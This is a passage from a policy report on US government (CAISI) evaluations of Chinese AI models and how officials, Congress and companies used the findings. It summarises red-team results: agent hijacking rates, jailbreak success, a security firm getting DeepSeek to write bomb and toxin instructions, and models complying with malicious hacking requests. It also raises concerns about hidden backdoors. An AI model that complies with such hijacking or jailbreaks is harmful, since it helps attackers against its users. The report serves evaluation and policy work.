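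The government's most recent figures therefore describe models that their developers have since replaced. CTGT's study suggests that the censorship has continued, since V4 Flash, a model of the same generation as V4 Pro, denied there was evidence of the Uyghur camps.

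## How the findings were presented and used

Most people learn of CAISI's findings from a press release, a news story or a politician's statement, which can leave out the conditions attached to a result. Officials and members of Congress have cited the findings repeatedly since September 2025, but government decisions that depended on them are much harder to find.

### The DeepSeek announcement

NIST announced the first assessment with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said the report made it clear that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In a post on X, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, he added that letting adversaries control AI posed serious risks to American security.

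"Dominates" fairly describes the cyber results, where the best American model solved over 80% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, but not the general knowledge results, where V3.1 came within about a point of the best American score on MMLU-Pro. NIST compared V3.1 with the best American model in its detailed findings, but in the summary at the top of the announcement it left out "best" and reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones. Someone who read only the summary would not have learned that V3.1 beat some of the American models on several benchmarks.

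"Foreign AI" also covers far more than the three models from one company that CAISI tested. The results provide no evidence about models from France or South Korea, and they did not reliably predict how other Chinese models would perform. GLM-5.2, for example, later withstood all the public hijacking attacks in CAISI's test.

The hijacking results are the best support for calling the models "dangerous". A company has good reason to avoid a model whose agents follow an attacker's instructions 12 times as often as another model's do. But the danger comes from criminals exploiting poor security, and CAISI did not find that China could control the models.

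CAISI's researchers were more careful than Lutnick. They wrote that the spread of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk", and Daily Security Review reported that the researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested. NIST kept the word "may" in its announcement but left out the other two cautions. Tom's Hardware pointed out that CAISI had not tested V3.2, DeepSeek's newest release.

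### Plainer notes from December 2025

CAISI presented its next assessment, a December 2025 note on Kimi K2 Thinking, very differently. The note had a neutral title and no statement from Lutnick. CAISI called the model the most capable from China at the time of its release before describing its weaknesses, and didn't advise for or against using it.

In May 2026, CAISI reported in a section heading of its note on DeepSeek V4 Pro that the model cost less than others of similar ability. NIST had publicised the opposite finding about DeepSeek seven months earlier. The new heading is good evidence against the suspicion that CAISI publishes only what suits American companies. However, a short technical note attracts less attention than a statement from a cabinet secretary, and someone who had read only the 2025 announcement would still think DeepSeek was the more expensive choice.

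### Kimi K3 and the argument over regulation

Politicians took a strong interest again in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. It immediately ranked first on Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models by how well they build web pages. According to Sputnik's *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (2026), a Russian state media report, K3 had 1,679 points and Anthropic's Fable 5 had 1,631. If these points work like chess ratings, people would prefer K3's page about 57% of the time. Although this lead was narrow and covered only one kind of task, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone.

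David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, called the ranking "concerning" on 17 July and warned that the United States could lose the AI race. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that Sacks was citing this risk to argue for light regulation.

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3's cyber abilities six days later. Lutnick cited it, and Sacks backed him, according to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026). Sacks now wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop because American models were still ahead, and by even more if unreleased models were counted. He concluded that President Trump's light approach to regulation was working.

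In little more than a week, Sacks drew the same conclusion from K3's success and from its failure. The CAISI result was useful to him as an argument, but he already held the position, so the result can't have been his reason for it.

The assessment was also too narrow to show who was ahead in AI as a whole, because UK AISI and CAISI tested only hacking, where K3 did badly. Other analysts' estimates that K3 was one to six months behind better support the claim that American models still led. CAISI did not measure unreleased models from either country, so it provided no evidence for Sacks's claim about a larger hidden gap. The reassurance about hacking lasted three weeks, until Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which could build the kind of browser attack that K3 had failed to complete.

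Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the CCP, used the same assessment to make the opposite point. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna quoted the finding that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, and asked how the Commerce Department would prevent incidents involving future Chinese models (Khanna 2026). That finding concerned which requests K3 would comply with, whereas Lutnick and Sacks had relied on an equally accurate finding about its capabilities.

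Khanna also asked why CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship, and whether it would test future models for Communist Party talking points. The letter cited press reports that publication of some CAISI assessments had been blocked. If those reports are right, people outside the government have seen only some of the office's work and can't tell how the missing assessments would change the overall findings.

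### Criticism and defence of the DeepSeek report

The fullest published criticism of the September 2025 report is the essay by Eric Hartford. Besides the objections to CAISI's methods discussed in earlier sections, Hartford criticized the motive behind the report. Lutnick had described it as part of an effort to keep the United States in the lead, and Hartford argued that this made it industrial policy presented as security research. Hartford did not object to a government promoting its own industry, as long as it admitted doing so.

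Commerce Department documents support much of the criticism that CAISI's evaluations serve American commercial interests. CAISI has orders to defend American technology against foreign regulation, and Lutnick used its first assessment to praise American companies. That motive doesn't by itself make the measurements wrong, and researchers from Cisco, FAR.AI and European institutes found similar weaknesses and political slants in Chinese models with their own tests. The motive is a better reason to doubt what CAISI chose to test and how it described the results, because a government has more freedom in those choices.

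Hartford also complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Meta's Llama, or with early American models such as GPT-3. Hartford argued that open models generally have fewer safeguards and that DeepSeek had spent less on safety training. The complaint about open models is partly wrong, because one of CAISI's four American models was the open-weight gpt-oss, which Hartford dismissed as extremely easy to jailbreak. But CAISI's full report found that gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model and, unlike them, did not help with most malicious requests under a well-known jailbreak. Still, CAISI tested only one open American model, and adding Llama would have made the comparison stronger. A comparison with GPT-3 would have shown the industry's progress since 2020, but would not have helped anyone choosing a model in 2025.

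Hartford also has an interest in the matter, as the maker of Dolphin, a family of models with the refusals deliberately removed. Hartford thinks users should decide what a model will do, and so is unlikely to see a missing refusal as a defect. Even so, Hartford agreed that companies should test any model for jailbreaks and add their own filters, and that sending sensitive data to DeepSeek's service was a concern. Hartford and CAISI mostly disagree about whether these are ordinary engineering problems or matters of national security.

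Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that the evaluation confirmed long-standing warnings that Chinese models were easier to subvert, pushed party narratives and were spreading fast. He compared the models to "Huawei on steroids". The first two points match what CAISI found about DeepSeek, although the model's tendency to push party narratives was weak in English. The Huawei comparison goes beyond the tests, because CAISI did not study how hard it would be for a company to replace a model.

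### Chinese reactions

DeepSeek is not known to have replied publicly to CAISI's findings. The most detailed Chinese reactions came in July 2026 and focused more on the US government's plans than on its measurements.

Chinese experts told the Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, that a ban on Chinese AI models would expose weaknesses in American AI and would not stop China's progress (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). One, the technology analyst Ma Jihua, said that American companies' use of Chinese models was a natural market choice and that Washington would probably be unable to enforce restrictions. The next day, the newspaper's *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) responded similarly to an American threat of sanctions over distillation.

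None of these experts disputed any of CAISI's scores. They argued that Chinese models were good and cheap enough for Americans to want them, which didn't require the scores to be wrong. CAISI's finding that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its closest American equivalent supports their argument.

Chinese institutions also test open models for some of the same weaknesses. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator has urged developers of open models to check more carefully for security flaws, and that a government-linked think tank has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. The article cites these efforts, alongside CAISI's tests, as a reason to think the two countries could cooperate. The CAISI results would be easier to use as a case for cooperation if they came without statements about American dominance.

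### What came before the evaluations

Several restrictions on Chinese AI were introduced before CAISI published its findings, so they cannot be based on those findings. Later decisions and proposals could be connected to the findings, but the evidence for a connection varies.

| Date | Decision or proposal | Connection with CAISI's findings |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Commerce Department adds Zhipu (now Z.ai) to the Entity List | None, came first |
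| Early 2025 | NASA and the US Navy tell staff not to use DeepSeek | None, came first |
| April 2025 | House select committee recommends action against DeepSeek | None, came first |
| Summer 2025 | Commerce Department drafts rules against Chinese open models | Possible, through unpublished tests |
| October 2025 | Congressman cites CAISI in support of a ban on government devices | Documented |
| April 2026 | Two House committees open a joint inquiry | Not the reason they gave |
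| July 2026 | Officials revive the idea of a wider ban | Plausible, but Kimi K3's success was the reported trigger |
| September 2026 | Bill to publicise the risks of Chinese open models advances | Plausible |
| November 2026 | New rule on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips | None known |
| November 2026 | House committees publish their joint report | Documented for one finding |

CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* attributes the early restrictions at NASA and the Navy to national-security concerns. Private security companies were already publishing their own warnings. In January 2025, Kela reported that it had got DeepSeek to write instructions for making bombs and untraceable toxins, according to Fortune (2025).

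In April 2025, the House select committee called DeepSeek a "profound threat" and accused it of sending Americans' data to China, as SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025) reported. The committee also thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had copied American models through distillation. It recommended stronger export controls and measures against the risks of Chinese models, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. CAISI's first published assessment appeared five months later and did not test the claims about data transfer or distillation.

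The draft rules of summer 2025 are a less certain case. Sputnik, citing Axios, reported that the Commerce Department had circulated rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models. Other officials blocked them for fear of stifling innovation. CAISI had published nothing on Chinese models at that point, but it had tested DeepSeek R1. Daniel Remler, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalled in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the testing took place within a week of R1's release, and that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not make up their minds. The people who drafted the rules worked in the same department as CAISI and could have seen the results, but there is no public evidence that they did.

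### Bans, contracts and chips

Axios reported on 20 July 2026 that the rise of Kimi K3 had prompted parts of the administration to try again to restrict foreign open models. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment had come out three days earlier, so officials could have read it, but the joint assessment of K3 did not exist yet.

The Washington Examiner's opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026) reported that by 27 July the White House and Congress were considering several proposals to ban or severely limit Chinese AI models. Most of Silicon Valley opposed the proposals. TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that people should use open models if they were excellent, while lobbyists on the other side wanted Washington to treat them as a security threat.

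An official who wanted a ban could cite CAISI's finding that K3 would attack a simulated company network, while an opponent could cite its claim that American models were comfortably ahead, which made a ban look less urgent. No general ban is known to have followed by early December.

Restrictions on the government's own use have gone further. In a 29 July 2026 letter to Lutnick, Cotton (2026), who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, noted that the Defense Department already barred its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek and that other agencies had blocked it internally. He proposed extending these bans to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government.

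Cotton did not mention CAISI in his letter, although Lutnick oversees it and had cited its work days earlier. He relied on a report from the consulting firm Booz Allen for the claim that Chinese models write less secure code for Americans. He also raised concerns about possible backdoors and warned that auditing a model gives only limited assurance. Someone who holds that view will want a ban even if a model does well in CAISI's tests.

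Export controls have even less to do with the evaluations. A White House official accused Moonshot of building K3 with banned Nvidia chips and by distilling American models, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). CAISI's published tests measure what a model can do, not which chips its developer used or where the training data came from.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argued that the K3 assessment lent some support to the distillation charge. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few examples of it. This would explain why K3 was strong in general coding but weak at building attacks. The same pattern would also appear if Moonshot had put little effort into training K3 to hack. GLM-5.3 scored much higher after Z.ai trained it on cyber tasks. The result is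 weak evidence for distillation and would be a poor basis for the sanctions Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened that month.

CAISI's estimates of how many months China lags behind the United States could still influence export policy, since the lag is one way to judge whether export controls are working. It would be an unreliable measure, because the lag could shrink if the controls failed, if Chinese developers became more efficient, or if CAISI changed its benchmarks.

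### Congress

The clearest early use of the findings was to support an existing bill, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios in October 2025 that he hoped the CAISI report would win the bill more support from both parties. His comment does not show that the report changed any votes.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the CCP began their joint inquiry on 29 April 2026. In the Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), the two Republican chairmen linked the inquiry to growing concern about distillation. The White House had accused China of large-scale distillation the week before, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*.

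The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that Congress advanced a bill in September to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones. CAISI's assessments would be an obvious source for such publicity.

#### The joint report of November 2026

The committees' report of 20 November contains the most important documented use of a CAISI finding. In their foreword, the chairmen cited NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. They also cited an American developer's conclusion that the model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. From this they concluded that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity.

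NIST's finding can't support that conclusion alone, because it ranks GLM-5.3 among open-weight models, and a model could lead that group while being a year behind the best closed ones. The comparison with Mythos Preview does bear on the lag. It comes from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but independent results also suggest that GLM-5.3 was only about four months behind on browser attacks. The chairmen were right that a six-month lag was no longer a safe assumption for building individual attacks, though GLM-5.3 may be further behind on long, multi-stage attacks.

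The House Homeland Security Committee also drew on a good deal of evidence from outside CAISI, including classified briefings, company documents and a joint advisory from three security agencies. The foreword describes an attacker who breached several South Korean banks using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) adds that the committees found a Chinese military tender for a cyber training facility that required DeepSeek. These cases concern how people use the models, which benchmarks can't measure.

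The committees made 12 recommendations. According to Smalley, they include:

- creating an American initiative to build open-weight models
- barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- requiring an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product
- evaluating Chinese models systematically.

CAISI would be the natural choice for the last of these, since the AI Action Plan already assigns it the task. Its work has not been systematic so far, because it has used different tests for different models. A fixed set of tests for every major release would make its results far easier for Congress to use.

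The bill of materials could matter just as much. A buyer of Cursor's Composer 2 would have had no reason to look up CAISI's findings on Moonshot's models without knowing that the product was built on one of them. Even then, the findings would only describe how the original model behaved, and further training can change that behavior.

The committees also found that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". On this view, a bad test score counts against a Chinese model, but a good score would not clear it, because a hidden problem might remain. That is reasonable for a military network, where even a small risk of a backdoor may be unacceptable. For a company that sorts customer complaints, the same standard would rule out a cheap and useful tool because of a danger that nobody has demonstrated.

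### Companies

No study has measured whether CAISI's warnings slowed the adoption of Chinese models. The little evidence available shows no sign of a large effect. In July 2026, ten months after the DeepSeek report, CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) described many companies as preferring Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones. Cotton's letter mentioned that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek for one of its Copilot products. IANS reported that DoorDash told the House committees its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers.

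Adoption might have grown even faster without the warnings. Banks and defence contractors have more reason to heed them than a delivery company does. To separate the effect of the warnings from that of falling prices and better models, a researcher would need to compare similar companies that did and did not take notice of them.

There are good reasons to expect a small effect. The committees agreed that running the models on American servers, as Airbnb does, greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. A company can also reduce the risk of hijacking by limiting what an agent is allowed to do. The committees also found that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance, so heeding the warning would often have meant paying more or accepting a weaker model.

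Companies that rent models through a cloud service may need CAISI's results most. Remler found only one case of a major cloud provider publicly claiming to have tested a Chinese model itself, Microsoft with DeepSeek R1. Microsoft now warns in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, which include the Chinese open-weight ones, and it leaves the safety checks to the customer. A small company without its own testers could use CAISI's hijacking results to decide which model to trust with its email, though no company is known to have described doing so.

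### Test, standardize, restrict

Remler's article, published in August 2026, is the most developed proposal for turning the evaluations into policy. Remler rejects both an immediate ban and leaving companies to decide for themselves. A ban can't recall models that people have already downloaded, and without published evidence it would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. The proposal has three steps:

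1. **Test.** CAISI would evaluate Chinese models regularly, if possible together with allied governments, and publish the results quickly. Remler estimates that an adequate testing operation would cost $60 million a year.
2. **Standardize.** NIST would work with American developers to define what a trustworthy model is, with limits for jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and alignment with a foreign adversary. The same standards would apply to American and Chinese models.
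3. **Restrict.** The Commerce Department would use the results to decide which models, developers and uses to restrict.

NIST can't make its standards compulsory, but they can become compulsory in practice. Its guidance on protecting sensitive government information was once voluntary, but defence contracts now require contractors to follow it. Remler expects cloud providers and large customers to adopt standards for AI models first, and federal purchasing rules to follow.

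The proposal would correct a weakness in how officials have used the findings. Lutnick and Sacks could each decide what a result meant after seeing it. If NIST had published a limit in advance, such as a maximum success rate for hijacking under a specified set of attacks, whether a model passed would not have depended on who interpreted the result. Applying the limit to American models would also address much of Hartford's complaint about protectionism.

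Setting the limits would be difficult, because the result of a hijacking test depends heavily on how hard the testers try. A strict limit on misuse might also exclude every open-weight model, including American ones, because anyone can remove their trained refusals. Testing can find a backdoor in a model but can't prove there are none.

Remler also overstates how damaging CAISI's results are. Remler writes that CAISI has found political alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, in Mandarin, English and other languages, but in CAISI's published results, DeepSeek V3.1 was less censored than the earlier R1-0528. Remler calls Chinese safeguards consistently weak, although GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests. Remler's claim that no Chinese model would come close to passing the new standards is premature, since nobody has written those standards yet.

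For the last step, Just Security cites two precedents under the Commerce Department's powers over foreign information technology. In 2024, the department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. The ban did not depend on how well the software worked. In January 2025, the department restricted a whole category of technology used in internet-connected cars if it came from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

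Under the first approach, the department could act against Moonshot or DeepSeek for their ties to the Chinese state without any test results. Evaluations could make a ban easier to defend in public, but a good score would not prevent one. CAISI's findings would matter much more under the second approach, because officials would need technical criteria to decide which models and uses to cover.

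## How well the assessments serve as national-security intelligence

An official deciding whether to keep a Chinese model off government networks needs to know what the model can do, how sure the testers are, and who is likely to use it and for what. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, thinks the government should be able to answer broader questions, such as how capable an open-weight model must be before it poses an unacceptable biological risk, how far ahead American developers are and what that means for export controls, and whether foreign models contain backdoors that make them unsafe for critical infrastructure.

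CAISI's assessments help a national-security official if they arrive in time, are accurate, cover what matters and add to what others already know. The official also has to trust that CAISI's superiors have not shaped the results.

### Timeliness

CAISI has taken between a week and eight months to publish its results.

| Model | Days from release to publication | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 253 | CAISI tested it within about a week |
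| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 to 60 | Published together with R1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 36 | Shorter assessment |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 30 or fewer | Tested in April 2026, published on 1 May |
| GLM-5.2 | 31 | 22 days to complete, 9 more to publish |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | Few tests, before the weights were out |
| GLM-5.3 | 34 | About 20 days after the weights came out |

*Red Lines*, which Daniel Remler wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in June 2026, proposed a 72-hour limit for assessing new model families and upgrades as large as the one from R1 to R1-0528. Officials, and allies where appropriate, would get any classified findings within 96 hours. No known assessment met the 72-hour limit, and the quickest, on Kimi K3, took 168 hours.

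Some of the delay came after testing. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report 8 July, but NIST released it on 17 July. The report gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it that day. The R1 results went unpublished for months, which Remler blamed on indecision among the Commerce Department's leaders. A larger staff would not solve that problem. Officials in the department could have read both sets of results before publication, but companies choosing a model had to wait.

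*Red Lines* argues that CAISI could work much faster if its leaders told it to. Private testers' experience suggests that 72 hours would still be difficult. Artificial Analysis, which runs standard tests on new models, had a score for GLM-5.3 four days after the model's launch, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* (2026). CAISI also prefers to download a model's weights so that its private questions stay private, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. CAISI can't start most of its work on such a model within three days of the launch unless it gives up that precaution.

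Rushed testing can also produce badly wrong results. Japanese AISI's first run, for example, made GLM-5.3 look almost harmless until the testers corrected the settings. *Red Lines* argues, however, that even a preliminary evaluation is better than none while American companies are adopting these models. The Kimi K3 assessment is a good example of how to publish one, because UK AISI and CAISI called it preliminary and said they had run only a selection of cyber tests. A short notice like this, followed by a full report some weeks later, would serve most users better than a single deadline.

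An earlier report on GLM-5.3 could have helped defenders judge how urgently to patch their software during the two weeks before anyone could download the model, though it would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing the weights. Defenders had Z.ai's own ExploitBench score from the first day, and it proved about right. But they had no way of knowing that at the time, and DeepSeek's figures for V4 Pro had been much more favourable than CAISI's.

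### Accuracy

Later evidence has supported most of CAISI's main findings. Outside testers also found that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak and that Chinese models were more censored in Chinese than in English. UK AISI ran its own short hacking exercises and found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the same American model CAISI had matched it to.

The finding about cost is the main one that has not lasted. NIST announced in September 2025 that DeepSeek lagged behind American models on cost as well as performance, but seven months later CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its closest American equivalent. In July 2026, UK AISI found a much larger cost difference between open-weight and closed-weight models of similar hacking ability, counting only tasks that both models solved every time.

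| Comparison | Open-weight model, per task | Closed-weight model, per task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 | $0.28 | $12.50 |
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $6.12 | $15.17 |

UK AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so actual costs may differ. It also compared V4 Pro with one of Anthropic's most expensive models, while CAISI chose the cheap GPT-5.4 mini. Neither result shows that the 2025 finding was wrong about the older DeepSeek model, but an official who still relied on it in 2026 would have misunderstood why American companies were buying Chinese models.

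A finding can also go out of date within weeks. *Red Lines* warned in June that a Chinese system judged in early 2026 to be unable to carry out cyberattacks on its own might be able to by the end of the year. CAISI found in July that Kimi K3 could break into a simulated company network but could not complete a browser attack. By August, GLM-5.3 could build such attacks. CAISI's July findings were accurate, but anyone planning for the autumn also needed an estimate of how soon a Chinese developer would close the remaining gap. CAISI publishes trend lines for past models but has left such forecasts to others.

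CAISI gives margins of error for its scores, but it states uncertainty less clearly in words. The summary of its GLM-5.2 report says the model appears "potentially more robust" to hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models, while the chapter on hijacking calls it "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. American intelligence agencies have a standard scale on which "probably" means a chance of 55 to 80%. If CAISI adopted this scale, officials could weigh its findings against those of the agencies.

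### Added value

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model, so CAISI's main advantage over private testers is its access to American models. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) had access to Mythos Preview in spring 2026, when Anthropic was restricting the model because of its hacking ability. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services, did not have access.

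This access changed the result for GLM-5.2. CAISI ran Mythos Preview and the other American models without their providers' filters, and Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench. The highest score from an American model then available to the public was 41%. A tester with only the public models would have placed the American frontier 16 points too low and underestimated how far behind GLM-5.2 was. If the filters had also blocked some of the attacks, the American lead would have looked smaller still.

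The private benchmarks add less than they may appear to. They helped show that DeepSeek's choice of tests had made V4 Pro look stronger than it was. CAISI placed the model eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's figures suggested two. But outside researchers using other tests also found that Chinese models lagged by several months. IFP argues that industry is already very good at measuring general capability, and its plan for CAISI assigns few staff to this work. IFP still sees some value in having the government check the results, since the government has no model to sell.

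Testers outside government have more trouble with questions that require secret or dangerous knowledge. IFP expects CAISI to work with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Experts at the national laboratories could also check whether a model's answers about biology are correct. CAISI did not check this for GLM-5.2.

### Coverage

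CAISI can measure only the models it has. It learns nothing from benchmarks about models that Chinese companies have not released, how many chips those companies used, or how the Chinese army uses their models.

CAISI has also tested a narrow selection of the available models. *Red Lines* names seven leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (Z.ai). CAISI has published full assessments of models from three of them. *Red Lines* recommends that the Commerce Department announce in advance which models it plans to test, and include every major release from all seven developers.

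Besides test results, CAISI's GLM-5.2 report includes background on Z.ai's finances, which helps show how easily the company could raise money for its next model. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, though revenue had doubled every year since 2022. The background section does not mention that Z.ai was on the Entity List or discuss its ties to the Chinese military. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report has an annex on Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force, as well as a classified annex.

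Evidence about how people use the models has to come from sources other than the assessments. Axios reported in August 2026 that researchers at the company Dream had found that an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. Z.ai said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. American officials would want to know who learned of those flaws first. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services, but testing GLM-5.3 could not show whether Z.ai had passed anything on to them.

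#### How far behind, or how dangerous?

*Red Lines* also objects to how most analysts, including those in government, frame the results. It argues that officials should ask whether a Chinese model can do a particular dangerous thing, and worry less about how far it trails the best American one. A criminal who can break into a hospital with a Chinese model is a threat even if an American model would do it faster. Officials who focus on the American lead can therefore become complacent as it grows, even while the danger increases, or alarmed as it shrinks, even when no important new ability has appeared.

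The Kimi K3 assessment measured how far K3 trailed the best American models, and the gap reassured White House adviser David Sacks. It also found that K3 could break into a weakly defended network, a finding more useful to a small company deciding whether to improve its defences.

But officials need the comparison with US models for some decisions. Export controls are meant to keep China behind, so the size of the gap is one sign of whether they work. UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, so it is also a practical measure of danger. Statements about absolute ability also depend on how realistic the test is, and the simulated network that K3 broke into had no defenders. CAISI could publish both the comparison and each model's absolute ability, testing every model on the same short list of dangerous tasks.

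### Independence

CAISI answers to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has used its results to promote American AI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) presents a plan to expand CAISI in 2027. The plan would pay for analysis of Chinese models, and would also promote the adoption of American AI abroad and America's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

Even so, CAISI has published results that don't help American companies. It reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than a comparable American model, and that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese models. The cost finding is better evidence of independence, because a potential customer could act on it, whereas GLM-5.2 still did worse than the American models.

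The published results may leave out assessments that officials chose to withhold. Representative Khanna's letter of August 2026 cited press reports that the publication of some assessments had been blocked, and the R1 results show that a finished test can go unpublished for months. *Red Lines* proposes naming the models in advance, which would help. If CAISI had promised a report on a particular model and none appeared, Congress and the press could ask why.

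The government has been more open about Chinese models than about its procedures for American ones. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some difference is reasonable, because companies have commercial secrets to protect and the weights of Chinese open models are already public. However, the difference makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the government holds both countries' models to the same standard.

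### What the intelligence agencies can add

In September 2026, NSA, CISA and the FBI published a very different kind of document about Chinese AI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of training their models on billions of tokens taken from American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this.

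The advisory says the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. It says they also sent requests through resellers that hid information about the user, and through a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", which got around the American companies' bans on certain regions. If one route stopped working, the requests moved automatically to another.

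The advisory states directly that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. CAISI could not have learned this by testing models, because K3's scores had more than one possible explanation. Establishing it requires evidence such as account records, payments or network traffic.

The agencies don't publish their evidence, though, so readers have to take most of the advisory on trust. At least one passage can't be entirely right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. This looks like an error in the dates or the list, and it does not undermine the general accusation. *Red Lines* reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all complained of distillation attacks. If the agencies relied on those companies' records,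 however, the advisory is not fully independent confirmation.

The advisory also recommends that American developers look for suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. CAISI's assessments make no recommendations, but CAISI could later help show whether these measures work. If Chinese developers depend on copied answers as heavily as the agencies say, losing access to American models should slow their progress on CAISI's benchmarks. New export controls could have the same effect, so CAISI would need to compare companies that lost access at different times.

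*Red Lines* proposes adding a classified testing programme at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Testers would study how Chinese models perform in military planning, cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons, using scenarios from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. They would use government computers because a commercial cloud provider could keep a record of sensitive questions. CAISI would give the laboratories its results as a starting point, and they would send back summaries that it could publish.

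Dividing the work between public and classified assessments is sensible, because CAISI's public results are most useful to companies and to officials without security clearances, while the most dangerous questions have to be studied in secret. But officials could cite a classified result to justify a ban, and nobody outside government would be able to check it.

### Allied institutes and private testers

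UK AISI is the closest equivalent to CAISI. It has tracked the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023, and it uses simulated networks to test how a model handles a long attack. It also reports practical details that help in judging a danger, such as that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused its hacking exercises but complied when testers asked again a few times.

Japan's AISI published its evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, 77 days after the model's launch and six weeks after CAISI published its own. AISI's most useful contribution was its account of its failed first run. Other testers can learn from it which settings to check, and officials can see why they should not trust a surprisingly low score.

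Having several government testers makes mistakes easier to catch, but only if their results are comparable. CAISI and Japan's AISI allowed different numbers of attempts when they ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, so a minister who saw their scores of 61% and 52% side by side might wrongly think the institutes disagreed.

*Red Lines* proposes that the State Department bring together a group of allies every month and have them agree within four months on a common way to test Chinese models. The group would begin with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Israel, the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan. The United States and ten other governments already belong to an international network of testing institutes. Remler considers it useful for exchanging methods but unsuitable for sharing intelligence, partly because some members also want good relations with China.

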